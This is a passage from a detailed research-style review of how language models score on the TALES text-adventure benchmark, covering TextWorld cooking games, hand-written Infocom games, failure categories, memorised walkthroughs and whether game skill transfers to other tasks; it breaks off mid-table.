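TALES, the suite in which Cui and colleagues compared prompts, is also the fullest source of recent TextWorld scores. The version of 1 December 2026 covers 76 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, so OpenAI's o3 at low, medium and high effort counts as three. Each configuration played 122 games five times, except Claude Fable 5, which played each game once. Every run used the same bare prompt, allowed up to 100 commands and kept the whole history of the run in the model's input. The runs took place between November 2024 and October 2026.

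The games come from five sources:

| Part | Games | Share of the TALES score |
|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | 10 | 8% |
| TextWorldExpress | 16 | 13% |
| ALFWorld | 12 | 10% |
| ScienceWorld | 30 | 25% |
| Jericho (hand-written games) | 54 | 44% |

Every game has the same weight, so a model that failed all the TextWorld games would lose only about 8 points overall. Nine of the 16 TextWorldExpress games are versions of Simon Says, in which the player only has to follow instructions. Cui and colleagues use these nine to check whether a model can do this at all over many turns.

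A run's score is the highest normalised score it reached, so an agent that burns the dinner keeps the points it had already earned.

### The ten cooking games

All ten TextWorld games are cooking games like those in the 2019 competition, one for each level of difficulty. The names of the game files list the settings:

| Level | Ingredients | Rooms | Work left to do on each ingredient | Maximum points |
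|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | none | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | cook | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | cut | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | none | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 9 | none | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 12 | none | 3 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | cut and cook | 5 |
| 8 | 3 | 6 | none | 5 |
| 9 | 3 | 6 | cut and cook | 11 |
| 10 | 3 | 12 | cut and cook | 11 |

Doors and containers start closed at every level. Cui and colleagues report an average solution length of 13.7 commands. According to Microsoft's project page for TALES, Level 1 takes 7 commands and Level 10 takes 44, so the nine levels below Level 10 must average about ten.

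Six of the levels, including Level 1, leave out cooking and so contain the same trap as the competition. The ingredients come already cooked, and an agent that follows the cooking directions anyway loses.

The settings also show that the ten games require less planning than the competition did. None of them uses TextWorld's "drop" setting, which limits what the player can carry and was the only part of the competition that required real planning.

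Each level has only one game, and all five runs replay it with the same house and recipe. The random seed changes only how the model chooses its words. Cui and colleagues also set the temperature (the amount of randomness in the model's choices) to zero where a model allows it.

This also weakens the protection that generated games normally give against memorisation. The ten games and the records of the runs are public, so a future model could learn the solutions from its training text. Nothing suggests that memorisation explains the current scores, and generating new games from different seeds would prevent it.

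### Scores on the cooking games

Fourteen configurations score 100 on TextWorld:

- Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5, Claude Fable 5, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6
- GPT-5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Luna, and o3 at medium and high effort
- Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot

Another 17 score between 90 and 100. The rest are spread across the range below 90, and eight small or old models score 0. o3 had already reached the top score of 100 in the older results on Microsoft's project page.

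Levels 3, 5, 7 and 9 have the same numbers of ingredients and rooms, and the same tasks, as the four kinds of game on which Adhikari and colleagues trained GATA in 2020. GATA scored about 26 on games like Level 9 after practising on 100 similar ones, choosing its commands from a list of admissible ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scores 100 at Level 9 without the list or any practice.

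Cui and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which they considered the best models at the time of writing, only on the hand-written games and not the generated ones, so neither has a TextWorld score. Both would very probably score at or near 100, since GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 do. Google's newer Gemini models are also missing, and the only Gemini model in the table is Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 80.8.

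### Level 10 decides the ranking

The 26 configurations with the highest overall TALES scores all get 100 on Levels 1 to 8. Thirteen of them also get 100 on Levels 9 and 10. The other thirteen are:

| Configuration | Level 9 | Level 10 | TextWorld score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 96.4 | 99.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 94.5 | 99.5 |
| o3, low effort | 100 | 90.9 | 99.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100 | 90.9 | 99.1 |
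| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100 | 87.3 | 98.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 100 | 72.7 | 97.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | 100 | 72.7 | 97.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100 | 63.6 | 96.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 54.5 | 95.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.9 | 61.8 | 95.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 100 | 47.3 | 94.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.9 | 29.1 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 100 | 14.5 | 91.5 |

Level 10 accounts for 96% of the points that these models lost. A TextWorld score in the nineties therefore usually means that the model can do everything except Level 10, but the average doesn't show how badly it did there. Qwen3.5-122B scored 91.5, only slightly below Claude Sonnet 4's 99.6, but in a typical run it earned fewer than two of the 11 points on Level 10, the hardest game.

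For the first five models in the table, the published standard deviations fit only four perfect runs and one imperfect run. GPT-5.6 Terra's imperfect run stopped at 4 points out of 11. These models can clearly solve Level 10 but sometimes slip. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by contrast, earned exactly 6 points in every run, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning earned exactly 8.

Each ingredient is worth three points (take, cut and cook), and the last two points require all three ingredients. Six points could mean that Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished two ingredients and never got the third. Eight points could mean that Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the third ingredient but skipped one step or did it wrong. Other combinations would give the same totals, so confirming either explanation would require reading the records of the runs.

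Weaker models also lose points on the easy levels. Several average exactly 25 at Level 2, which most likely means they score one point out of four in every run. An agent gets that score if it picks up the only ingredient and then cooks it the wrong way, which ends the game.

### What makes Level 10 harder

Models struggle when they have to find and prepare three ingredients in a large house. They can usually handle a long recipe or a large house alone. Level 9 has an equally long recipe, and 24 of the 26 configurations solve it every time. Level 6 also has 12 rooms, and all 26 solve it.

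This combination makes the game long. About 14 of the 44 commands in the solution deal with the cookbook, the knife, the food and the meal, and the other 30 or so are for walking and for opening doors and containers. A model has to keep track of the recipe, the map and the locations of three foods throughout. It can use 56 commands beyond those 44, which is enough for a systematic search but not for aimless wandering.

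Planning is a less likely explanation, because the steps never interfere with each other. Level 10 mostly tests whether a model can search efficiently, remember what it has found and, forty commands later, still follow the recipe exactly.

The evidence is thin, however, because Level 10 is a single house, and one ingredient in it may be unusually well hidden. A better experiment would compare results from, say, 20 houses generated with the Level 10 settings and 20 with the Level 9 settings. TextWorld makes this easy, and the experiment would also show whether the models that score 100 can do so reliably in unpublished houses.

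### Three competencies

Scores don't explain why a run failed. Cui and colleagues therefore divide an agent's work into three competencies:

- Rule learning is working out from the game's replies how the world and the parser behave. An agent whose command "put carrot in pan" is rejected should conclude that it needs another phrase, such as "cook carrot with stove".
- Situated awareness is knowing where one is, what is within reach and what condition it is in. It comes close to state tracking.
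- Strategic action is choosing commands that help to reach the goal, such as opening the fridge before walking to the far end of the house. It takes in both planning and exploration.

Two programs look for failures of the first two kinds. They replay the agent's recorded commands in the game and read the complete state from the engine along the way. The agent never sees this state, which the programs use only to mark finished runs.

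The first program counts rule-learning failures, mainly commands that the agent repeats although they have already failed. The second counts errors of awareness, which come in three varieties:

- A hallucination is a command about something that doesn't exist in the game. The agent types "take salt" in a house without salt, perhaps because real kitchens have some.
- A stale reference is a command that relies on facts that are out of date. The agent tries to take the carrot from the fridge although it put the carrot in its inventory ten turns ago.
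- A scope violation is a command about something real but out of reach. The agent tries to use the stove while standing in the garden.

The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A better record of past events should reduce stale references and scope violations, but would do less to reduce hallucinations, which may come from the model's general knowledge about kitchens.

### What the failure counts show

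The ten best configurations average between 4.4 and 9.5 of these failures per game, compared with a median of 32 over all configurations. Ranking the configurations from fewest to most failures gives nearly the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest TALES score. The rank correlation is 0.87, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation.

A single command must be able to count as more than one failure, because a run has at most 100 commands and several weak models average more than 100 failures per game. Phi-3-medium averages 152.9. The failure counts therefore don't show how many turns a model wasted.

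The correlation also overstates how much the failures explain, because winning itself lowers the failure count. A cooking game ends when the player eats the meal, so a model that wins after 44 commands has much less time to make mistakes than one that wanders until command 100.

There are also exceptions in both directions. Llama 4 Maverick averages only 11.6 failures per game, about as few as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning, but it scores 15.5 on TALES, compared with 52.5 for Claude. Gemma 4 31B averages 132.6 failures and still scores 35.1. A low count may only mean that an agent takes harmless but useless actions, which the two programs are not designed to detect.

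### Why the programs can't detect bad strategy

Cui and colleagues say they left strategy out because calling a command a strategic failure requires knowing that the agent should have known better. A pointless command looks the same as an attempt to find out what an object does.

One hand-labelled error comes from a science task in which the agent has to freeze some lead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet opened the kitchen freezer while looking for the metal, and this counted as an error because a freezer is a very unlikely place to find lead. That is reasonable in a realistic kitchen. In a TextWorld house, where the generator may leave a sandwich on the floor of a dish-pit, searching unlikely places is often right. The program would register the same event in both cases, a valid command that opened a container.

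TextWorld's engine always has a sequence of commands that wins the game, but a program that counted a player's departures from it would overstate the player's mistakes. The sequence depends on hidden facts, such as which cupboard holds the potato, and looking in the wrong cupboard first is not a mistake. The count would also penalize equally good routes, as the engine's intermediate reward does.

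A repeated failure or a reference to a missing object is different, because the agent has already read the evidence against the command. Researchers can judge strategy only indirectly, by reading transcripts or measuring whether an agent still makes progress.

### Repeating what doesn't work

Cui and colleagues did read some transcripts. They took 28 runs of four Claude configurations on seven of the most difficult games, and labelled every command that showed a failure of reasoning. They used an older scheme with four categories. The table shows the average number of errors per game:

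| Configuration | Ignoring feedback | Pointless or illogical actions | Getting lost | Using things that aren't there | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | 5.4 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 10.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 12.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 25.3 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 39.1 |

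Ignoring feedback is the most common error for all four, and it accounts for most of the difference between strong and weak models. In Zork, Claude 3.5 Haiku typed "pray" and got the reply that its prayers might be answered if it prayed enough. It kept praying for 36 commands, more than a third of the number it was allowed.

The other errors are more ordinary. On a science task, the same model walked from the kitchen through the hallway to the workshop, picked up a pot of lead, and then tried to return to the kitchen without going through the hallway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning moved to the kitchen and then tried to take a red wire that it had last seen in the workshop.

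These samples are small, the researchers labelled them themselves, and all four configurations are long out of date. But the pattern agrees with the automatic counts, and a much larger analysis found the same tendency to repeat.

### How runs stall in the hand-written games

That larger analysis covers only the 54 hand-written games, where the leading models still do badly. It doesn't include TextWorld, so the same habits may not explain why models fail its Level 10 cooking game.

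The researchers compared five configurations without explicit reasoning to five with it. The first group was Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1. The second was Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, and o3 at two levels of effort. Each configuration played every game five times:

| Behaviour | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
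| Runs that used all 100 commands without finishing | 99.2% | 96.4% |
| Commands that the parser rejected | 9.7% | 6.9% |
| Runs in which the agent repeated a cycle of commands | 52.4% | 51.2% |
| Runs that gained points in the last 25 commands | 19.5% | 33.6% |
| New observations in the last quarter of a run | 37.9% | 52.8% |
| First-time commands that led to a new state | 65.8% | 76.5% |

The scores in the first row are low partly because many of these games are so long that even following a walkthrough earns full points in only 20 of the 54 within 100 commands. But seven of them can be finished in 50, and even the best models don't finish those consistently.

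The parser rejects fewer than one command in ten, so it is not the main obstacle either. A typical agent notices when a command fails and tries another phrase, but it misses larger conclusions, such as that its whole approach to a puzzle is wrong. In about half of all runs, the agent ends up in a cycle.

In one run of Zork, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 40 points by command 71. It spent the remaining commands walking through places it had already visited and retrying actions that had failed.

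Cui and colleagues conclude that strategic action is the main bottleneck. An agent tries everything obvious, runs out of ideas, but keeps moving. This fits what Liu and colleagues found in TextWorld houses, where agents seldom investigated anything their task didn't require.

Exploration may improve without any change to the model. *DORA Explorer* (2026) tested a method that lets a model decide at each turn whether and how strongly to explore. With this method, Llama 3.1 8B visited substantially more distinct states in the TALES games than with ordinary prompting.

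### What explicit reasoning improved

The configurations with reasoning were better at finding new places and scoring new points late in the game, and the new things they tried worked more often. They were hardly better at avoiding cycles.

The comparison overstates the effect of reasoning, because most of the models in the second group are also newer and stronger in other ways. Cui and colleagues also ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet both with and without reasoning, which is a fairer test. Reasoning cut its hand-labelled errors nearly in half and lowered the automatic count from 15.7 to 11.2 per game. But its TALES score rose only from 52.1 to 52.5, and its TextWorld score stayed at 97.3. The scores probably changed so little because the model already had enough spare commands to recover from small mistakes and could not get past the hard parts with or without reasoning.

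That model reasoned little, however. It never used more than 700 tokens at a time in a long run of Zork, though it was allowed 4,096. Raising o3's reasoning effort from low to medium increased its TALES score from 54.8 to 58.7, but high effort brought no further gain, with a score of 58.0.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning also suggests why a long game is harder than its steps taken separately. Early in a game, the model mostly writes about where to go and what to investigate. Later it works out rules and restates its situation. It can do each of these things separately, but it often fails when one step requires several at once. It usually corrects a mistake that produces an immediate error message, but if the consequences appear only much later, it often can't trace them back to the mistake.

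### Whether more steps would help

Giving the older models more commands didn't fix the problem. When Cui and colleagues let o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet play Zork for 1,000 commands, o3's score rose only from 13.3% to 20.9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning got stuck, typing "quit" over and over after command 479.

They then gave seven newer models 300 commands instead of 100 on all the games, with one run each. Scores changed little in the generated games, but some models gained up to 16.4 points in the hand-written ones. Claude Opus 4.6 in particular was still reaching new states when it hit the old limit.

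The researchers looked in the first 100 commands, mostly from the generated games and the science tasks, for predictors of which models gain from a longer run. The best predictor was how varied an agent's observations in commands 71 to 100 were compared with those in its first 30. Ranking the seven models by this measure gave the same order as their later gains, except that two pairs of neighbours were swapped (a rank correlation of 0.93). Another good predictor was how often an agent stalled for at least 15 commands and then started scoring again.

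Models with many rule-learning failures tended to gain little from extra commands (a correlation of −0.82), while the correlation for errors of awareness was much weaker (−0.39). This makes sense because reaching for an object in the wrong room wastes one turn, whereas an agent that repeats failed commands will keep doing so until its budget runs out.

Seven models are very few for this kind of analysis, especially when researchers test several signs. The seven also include both large models and small ones, such as GPT-5.4 nano, so almost anything that separates large from small would have predicted the gains. Still, the result suggests that how an agent plays an easy game can be informative even when its score isn't.

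The behaviour analysis predates the two strongest models in TALES. In their first 100 commands on the hand-written games, GPT-6 Astra averages 7.1 automatically detected failures and Claude Opus 5.5 averages 8.2, only slightly better than the 7.7 to 11.6 of the ten leading configurations. According to Cui and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra differs most from earlier models in how it responds to setbacks. Earlier models tended to get stuck in a loop after a death or an unexpected event, whereas GPT-6 Astra recovers and continues with its plan.

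## Whether success carries over to other games and tasks

A TextWorld score is interesting mainly as a proxy, a stand-in for something harder to measure, such as how well the same agent would do in an unfamiliar game, a real kitchen or an office. Using it this way takes three premises:

- TextWorld scores measure planning and state tracking.
- Other tasks require the same planning and state tracking.
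- Agents that rank high in TextWorld also rank high on those other tasks.

The premise about ranking is the easiest to check because it requires only two sets of scores. But it could be true even if the other premises are false. If some models are better than others at nearly everything, they will also score higher in TextWorld, whatever it measures.

The cooking games behind most recent scores test state tracking, because an agent has to remember a recipe, a map and the condition of its food for up to 44 commands. But the organisers of the 2019 competition concluded that the games need little long-term planning. An agent can sometimes score well in a text adventure without understanding the words.

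### Scoring well without reading

Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021), in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, trained DRRN, a reinforcement learner that rates each command on a list, on 12 hand-written games from Jericho. They gave it three kinds of input and measured its average score at the end of training, as a share of the maximum:

| Input | Final score |
|---|---|
| Normal text | 21% |
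| Only the name of the location, with readable commands | 12% |
| A meaningless code for each text and each command | 25% |

In the living room of Zork, a person reads about a rug and a trophy case and types "move rug". The agent with coded input received 0x6fc instead and chose 0x3a04. The same text always had the same code, but changing one word changed the code entirely. The agent could therefore recognize a situation it had met before, but could not tell whether two different situations were similar.

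This agent did best overall. It scored lower than the agent with normal text on only one game, Zork I. On Pentari, it earned 51.9 out of 70 points, while the agent with normal text earned 26.5.

The agent with coded text could do this because it was tested on the game it had practised. Each agent played one game for 100,000 steps and chose from the admissible commands, so it only had to recognize a situation and recall which command had worked there. Random events made little difference. When Yao and colleagues varied them from run to run, the agents with normal and coded text both scored about 17%.

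The agent with normal text had also learned little that it could use elsewhere. The researchers took the part of the network that reads text, trained on Zork I, and retrained the rest on Zork III for 10,000 steps. This agent did worse than the one with codes, which started from scratch and got about 0.3 points out of 7. A third agent was also trained to work out which command had come between two successive texts. It got about 1 point, more than agents that had trained on Zork III alone for ten times as long.

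Yao and colleagues recommended training agents on one set of games and testing them on others. TextWorld was built for this, and a code memorised in one house is useless in the next. Their experiment is therefore more a reason to doubt scores on familiar games than to doubt TextWorld. A language model may also be familiar with a game because it has read the solution.

### Scores on hand-written games

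The 54 hand-written games that Cui and colleagues use in TALES vary far more than TextWorld's houses do. One, 9:05, follows an office worker's morning, while Anchorhead is a horror story in the style of H. P. Lovecraft. The shortest take 17 commands to finish and the longest more than 500.

The table groups all 76 configurations by their TextWorld score and shows how they did on the hand-written games within 100 commands:

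| TextWorld score | Configurations | Lowest hand-written score | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 8.6 | 16.9 | 22.8 |
| 90 to 99.9 | 17 | 5.0 | 9.6 | 16.1 |
| 60 to 89.9 | 16 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 6.9 |
| below 60 | 29 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 5.4 |

Across this range, the ranking premise holds quite well. Every configuration that scored above 10 on the hand-written games scored at least 97 in TextWorld, so doing well in the cooking games seems necessary for doing well in the hand-written ones.

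A high TextWorld score is far from sufficient for doing well on the hand-written games, and it is a poor guide to how the strong models rank on them. The 14 configurations that scored 100 in TextWorld scored between 8.6 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 22.8 (Claude Fable 5) on the hand-written games. Small differences near the top of the TextWorld scale can also be reversed. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 100 in TextWorld to GPT-5.6 Terra's 98.7, but Terra led by 14.5 to 9.9 on the hand-written games.

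A low TextWorld score can also mislead. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored far below Claude 3.5 Haiku in TextWorld but slightly above it on the hand-written games (5.4 to 5.0). If the format of Haiku 4.5's answers caused its low TextWorld score, that score did not measure its skill.

Failure counts distinguish the 14 tied models better than their scores do. The three models with the fewest automatically detected failures per game (4.4 to 5.5) have the three highest scores on the hand-written games, and the three with the most (9.7 to 13.2) have the three lowest. This is partly circular, because the counts include failures in the hand-written games.

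The table does not show that the cooking games and the hand-written games share particular skills. Cui and colleagues also compared each model's overall TALES score with its average on Simon Says, where the player only has to repeat instructions, and found a correlation of 0.79. Simon Says needs no planning or exploration, and its nine versions make up only 7% of the TALES score. When the models range from tiny ones that can barely follow an instruction to the best in the world, almost any test will put them in roughly the right order.

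### What five times as many commands change

Most of the hand-written games are too long for 100 commands, since 33 of the 54 walkthroughs take longer than that to reach their final score. (Cui and colleagues give an average walkthrough length of 87, but this must count at most 100 commands per game.) They therefore gave the two strongest models 500 commands per game, with five runs of each. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 reasoned at maximum effort and kept the whole history, but they couldn't save, restore or undo, and the prompt didn't mention the limit.

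The researchers also publish a score for each game, so it is possible to average the short and long games separately. In this table, a game is short if a walkthrough earns every point within 100 commands:

| | All games, 100 commands | All games, 500 commands | 20 short games, 500 commands | 34 long games, 500 commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 24.9 | 66.9 | 98.0 | 48.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.0 | 57.0 | 81.4 | 42.6 |
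| Walkthrough | 58.2 | 95.8 | 100.0 | 93.3 |

The figure for 100 commands greatly understates what GPT-6 Astra can do. With 500 commands, it solves the short games almost perfectly. Many earlier models had stalled by command 100 and gained little from more turns.

The extra commands didn't close the gap to the walkthroughs, though. GPT-6 Astra was 29 to 33 points behind at every budget from 100 to 500 commands. In 21 games, a walkthrough reaches the maximum score within 500 commands, but none of GPT-6 Astra's five runs did. These games account for 76% of the gap. In one of them, Inhumane, a walkthrough needs fewer than 200 commands, but GPT-6 Astra averaged 20 points out of 100.

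A walkthrough is a harsh standard because it records the moves of someone who already knows the solution and doesn't need to explore. The 58.2 is not what a first-time player would score in 100 commands, and TALES includes no human scores. An agent might be able to score higher than 58.2, because a walkthrough may collect its points later than necessary.

TextWorld is a better proxy for the short games on this list than for the long ones. Its ten cooking games take between 7 and 44 commands, so they resemble the short games, which the best model also solves when it has time to explore. On the long games, even the two strongest models earn less than half the points, and a TextWorld score is weak evidence of how well a model will play them. Length may not be the only reason for the low scores, because the long games probably also have harder puzzles.

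### Remembered walkthroughs

GPT-6 Astra said on its first move in Zork that it knew the classic walkthrough. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had earlier shown a similar sign of prior knowledge when its written reasoning mentioned a grue, a Zork monster the game had not yet named. Such knowledge is a serious flaw in any comparison between TextWorld and the hand-written games, because a newly generated TextWorld house has no published solution for a model to recall.

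The scores suggest that this matters. Both of the strongest models did much better on Zork I, the most famous game in the series, than on Zork II:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Commands a walkthrough needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zork I | 85.7 | 100.0 | between 300 and 400 |
| Zork II | 56.9 | 41.0 | between 200 and 300 |

Zork II is the shorter game, so fame is a more natural explanation than length, although its puzzles may simply be harder.

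Memory can't fully explain GPT-6 Astra's scores either, since it scored only 10.0 on Sorcerer and 11.7 on Spellbreaker, which are also well-known games from Zork's publisher. A remembered solution is also less useful if an unexpected event interrupts it. GPT-6 Astra recovers from such setbacks better than earlier models did, and to recover it has to work out where it is in the game and which steps still apply. A high score on a remembered game can therefore still be evidence of state tracking, but it is weak evidence that the model could have found the solution on its own.

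For the proxy argument, this means that the real gap between generated and hand-written games may be larger than the scores suggest, because models would probably do worse on hand-written games that nobody has written about. The ranking of models on the hand-written games also partly reflects how much text they were trained on and how much of it they retained.

Cui and colleagues tried GPT-6 Astra on one less documented game, Break-In, with built-in hints switched off. In the game, a cockerel guards a chicken coop. At command 177, the model's reasoning connected a red hat with a cockerel's red comb. The model put on the hat at command 217, and at command 231 the cockerel inspected its head and let it in. Puzzle games are supposed to test this kind of insight, and the result is encouraging, but it comes from one puzzle in one run.

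The problem gets worse with time, because an obscure game stops being obscure once researchers publish transcripts of it and the next model trains on them. The researchers propose using games created for the test, with one model writing them, another playing them, and a human acting as intermediary. TextWorld already generates new games on demand, though they are far simpler.

### A second test on hand-written games

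*TextQuests* tests models on 25 games from Infocom, Zork's publisher, with up to 500 commands per game. It is more lenient than TALES in that it saves the game after every command and lets the agent return to any earlier point, as people did when they played these games. It scores agents by the share of essential puzzles and milestones they have passed, rather than by the games' own points, which often reward exploration more than progress through the story.

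Several models from the first results, in 2025, also appear in TALES, including these three:

| Model | TextWorld | Hand-written games in TALES, 100 commands | Progress in TextQuests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100.0 | 17.2 | 37.8% |
| o3, high effort | 100.0 | 16.1 | 30.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.6 | 12.3 | 24.7% |

The three models rank in the same order on both tests of hand-written games, but their scores on TextWorld are nearly the same. The matching order isn't very strong confirmation, because it covers only three models and some of the games, such as Zork and Wishbringer, are in both tests.

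DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.0 on the hand-written games in TALES, below the 1.5 of the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B. In TextQuests, where each response contains brief reasoning and then a command, it made 15.2% progress, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Flash. This fits the suspicion that R1's low scores in TALES come from the form of its answers.

*TextQuests* also describes mistakes that look like failures of state tracking. In Zork I, models misremembered which room they had dropped a matchbook in. In Wishbringer, most of them climbed a cliff and then couldn't get down, although they only had to reverse the directions they had used to climb it. The history of play can exceed 100,000 tokens in these games. Remembering a recipe for 44 commands takes the same skill in principle, but an agent that can do that may still lose track of the game's state over 500.

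### From text to a simulated house

The best-known attempt to carry skills out of TextWorld is *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), which lets an agent practise household tasks in text and then perform them in a 3D simulation. The tasks, such as heating a potato and putting it on the countertop, come from an existing set called ALFRED and take place in 120 simulated rooms. *ALFWorld* describes each scene in PDDL, the standard planning language, and uses TextWorld's engine to run a text version of the room with the same objects.

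Their agent, called BUTLER, has three parts:

- The first part reads text and writes commands. It learns only in the text version.
- When the agent is in the 3D house, a vision program identifies the objects in the camera image and fills in a template such as "On table 1, you see a mug 1".
- A controller turns a command such as "go to fridge 1" into individual movements, using a ready-made map of the room.

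Reinforcement learning failed at this task. The researchers estimated the chance of randomly writing a valid ten-token command at about 7 in 10⁴⁴, so the agent never earned a reward to learn from. They switched to imitation learning, in which the agent plays and a rule-based expert shows it the right command in the situations it reaches.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that the agents completed in rooms they had never seen. The first row is one agent that learned all six types of task, and the others are agents that each learned one type:

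| Task | Text version | 3D house, perfect vision and movement | 3D house, own vision and controller | 3D house, goals in people's own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six types | 35 | 26 | 10 | 3 |
| Put an object somewhere | 50 | 31 | 24 | 10 |
| Examine an object under a lamp | 39 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean an object and put it away | 74 | 41 | 22 | 22 |
| Heat an object and put it away | 83 | 60 | 16 | 5 |
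| Cool an object and put it away | 91 | 27 | 19 | 17 |
| Put two objects somewhere | 65 | 29 | 8 | 0 |

Some skill clearly transferred, since none of these agents had practised in the 3D house. Shridhar and colleagues say that the agents learned routines, such as searching all the drawers in a kitchen for a knife. But the agents succeeded much less often in the 3D house than in the text version. Some of the drop comes from the vision program and from collisions, both of which the column with perfect vision and movement leaves out. The rest comes from differences between the two worlds. For example, a large pot fits into a microwave in the text version but not in the 3D house.

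Success in text also poorly predicted which tasks would go well in 3D. Cooling had the highest score in the text version but came fifth out of six in 3D with perfect vision and movement. These comparisons are rough because each task type had only 17 to 31 test tasks. The researchers also chose the best of eight trained agents by their text scores, which inflates the scores in the first column.

The strongest result for text came from a comparison by Shridhar and colleagues. They trained one agent only in text and another only in the 3D house, for the same number of practice runs, and tested both in the 3D house with perfect vision and movement. In familiar rooms, the agent trained in the house succeeded more often, at 33.6% against 27.1%. In new rooms, the agent trained in text did better, at 34.3% against 23.1%, and its training ran about seven times as fast. The researchers suggest that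 text lets an agent concentrate on the task without having to cope with physical mishaps.

The ALFWorld result is evidence that practising a task in text can help an agent perform the same task in a 3D environment. It isn't evidence about whether skill at the cooking games or Coin Collector carries over, because ALFWorld's text version deliberately copied the goals, objects and rooms of the 3D tasks. The controller also had a map, so the agent didn't need to explore as it would in a TextWorld house.

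The cooking scores don't reliably predict scores in the text version of ALFWorld, one of the five parts of TALES, even though the engine and the household setting are the same. OpenAI's o1 scored 97.8 in TextWorld and 28.3 in ALFWorld, and Llama 3.1 405B scored 90.9 and 31.7. ALFWorld's tasks average only about six commands, but its only response to a failed command is "Nothing happens", while TextWorld explains what went wrong, so an agent that relies on helpful error messages will do much worse in ALFWorld.

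Researchers still use ALFWorld to test whether skills carry over. *CAST* (2026) trains agents on three games, then tests them without further training on ALFWorld's text version and on WebShop, a simulated online store. In ALFWorld, *CAST* lists the admissible commands at every turn, so it doesn't test whether agents can find wording that the game accepts.

### Practising on games to improve at something else

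When Côté and colleagues released TextWorld, they hoped that its simple generated games would serve as "stepping stones toward more complex games", so that an agent could train on easy ones and work its way up to Zork. Progress on Zork has instead come from language models trained on enormous amounts of general text. Cui and colleagues trained a small model on generated games, but they left the hand-written games out of that experiment because the model was already struggling with the science tasks.

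Newer work tests a broader version of the idea, in which practice on games improves a language model's reasoning in general. Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, by reinforcement learning on 100 games. These are not text adventures. The model sees a grid of characters that shows where everything is, and it picks an action by name. For comparison, the researchers used the same method to train one copy of the model on 100 maths problems and another on 100 programming problems. They then gave all of them 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles in areas such as algebra, graphs and geometry:

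| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 56.04% |
| Programming | 58.98% |
| Maths | 62.29% |
| Games | 63.48% |

The gain of more than seven points over the original model is substantial. The lead over maths training is only 1.19 points (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 2.02), and maths training did better on the geometry problems. Reasoning Gym also includes a category of games, so it has some similarity to the training. Results were inconclusive on competition maths and on SWE-bench, in which a model fixes real problems in software projects.

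Other researchers report similar gains. *Stratagem* (2026) trains models by having them play games against themselves, giving extra weight to runs whose reasoning looks abstract enough to be useful elsewhere. It reports substantial improvements in maths, general reasoning and programming. *Play to Generalize* (2025) uses visual games and finds that the gains depend on the game. Training on Snake gave the best results on CLEVR+, a visual reasoning test, while a rotation game helped more with geometry.

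These studies support the idea that games can teach something general, but they don't show that a high score in a game is a sign of general ability. Practising Snake might improve a model's maths a little, but a model that is excellent at maths might still play Snake badly. The differences between games are also a reason to doubt that gains from grid or visual games would hold for TextWorld's kitchens.

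### Software and other real work

Models that score below 25 on the hand-written games in 100 commands also complete long software tasks as programming agents, which suggests that a text adventure score is not a good proxy for general competence.

Part of the explanation is the limit of 100 commands, which makes GPT-6 Astra look much weaker at these games than it is. Software tasks are also easier in several ways. Someone usually states the goal, the tools come with documentation, and a programmer can undo a bad edit. Creus Castanyer and colleagues note that a programming agent can run tests and use the results to decide what to do next. An adventure game may not reveal its goal, and a mistake may become apparent only hundreds of commands later. Language models have also had far more training on code than on text adventures.

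The comparison weakens the ranking premise, because a low score on a text adventure doesn't limit what a model can do at work. At the top of the TextWorld scale, fourteen configurations tie at 100, so their scores can't predict their order on software tasks. Scores from a test with a much wider spread, such as the 500-command runs on hand-written games, could at least be checked against that order.

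Cui and colleagues defend the broader relevance of text adventures on other grounds. They say that the three competencies they measure, rule learning, situated awareness and strategic action, "aren't specific to text games", and they give examples from programming:

| Competency | Failure in a text adventure | Failure in programming |
|---|---|---|
| Rule learning | repeating a command that the parser has rejected | making the same syntax mistake again after an error message |
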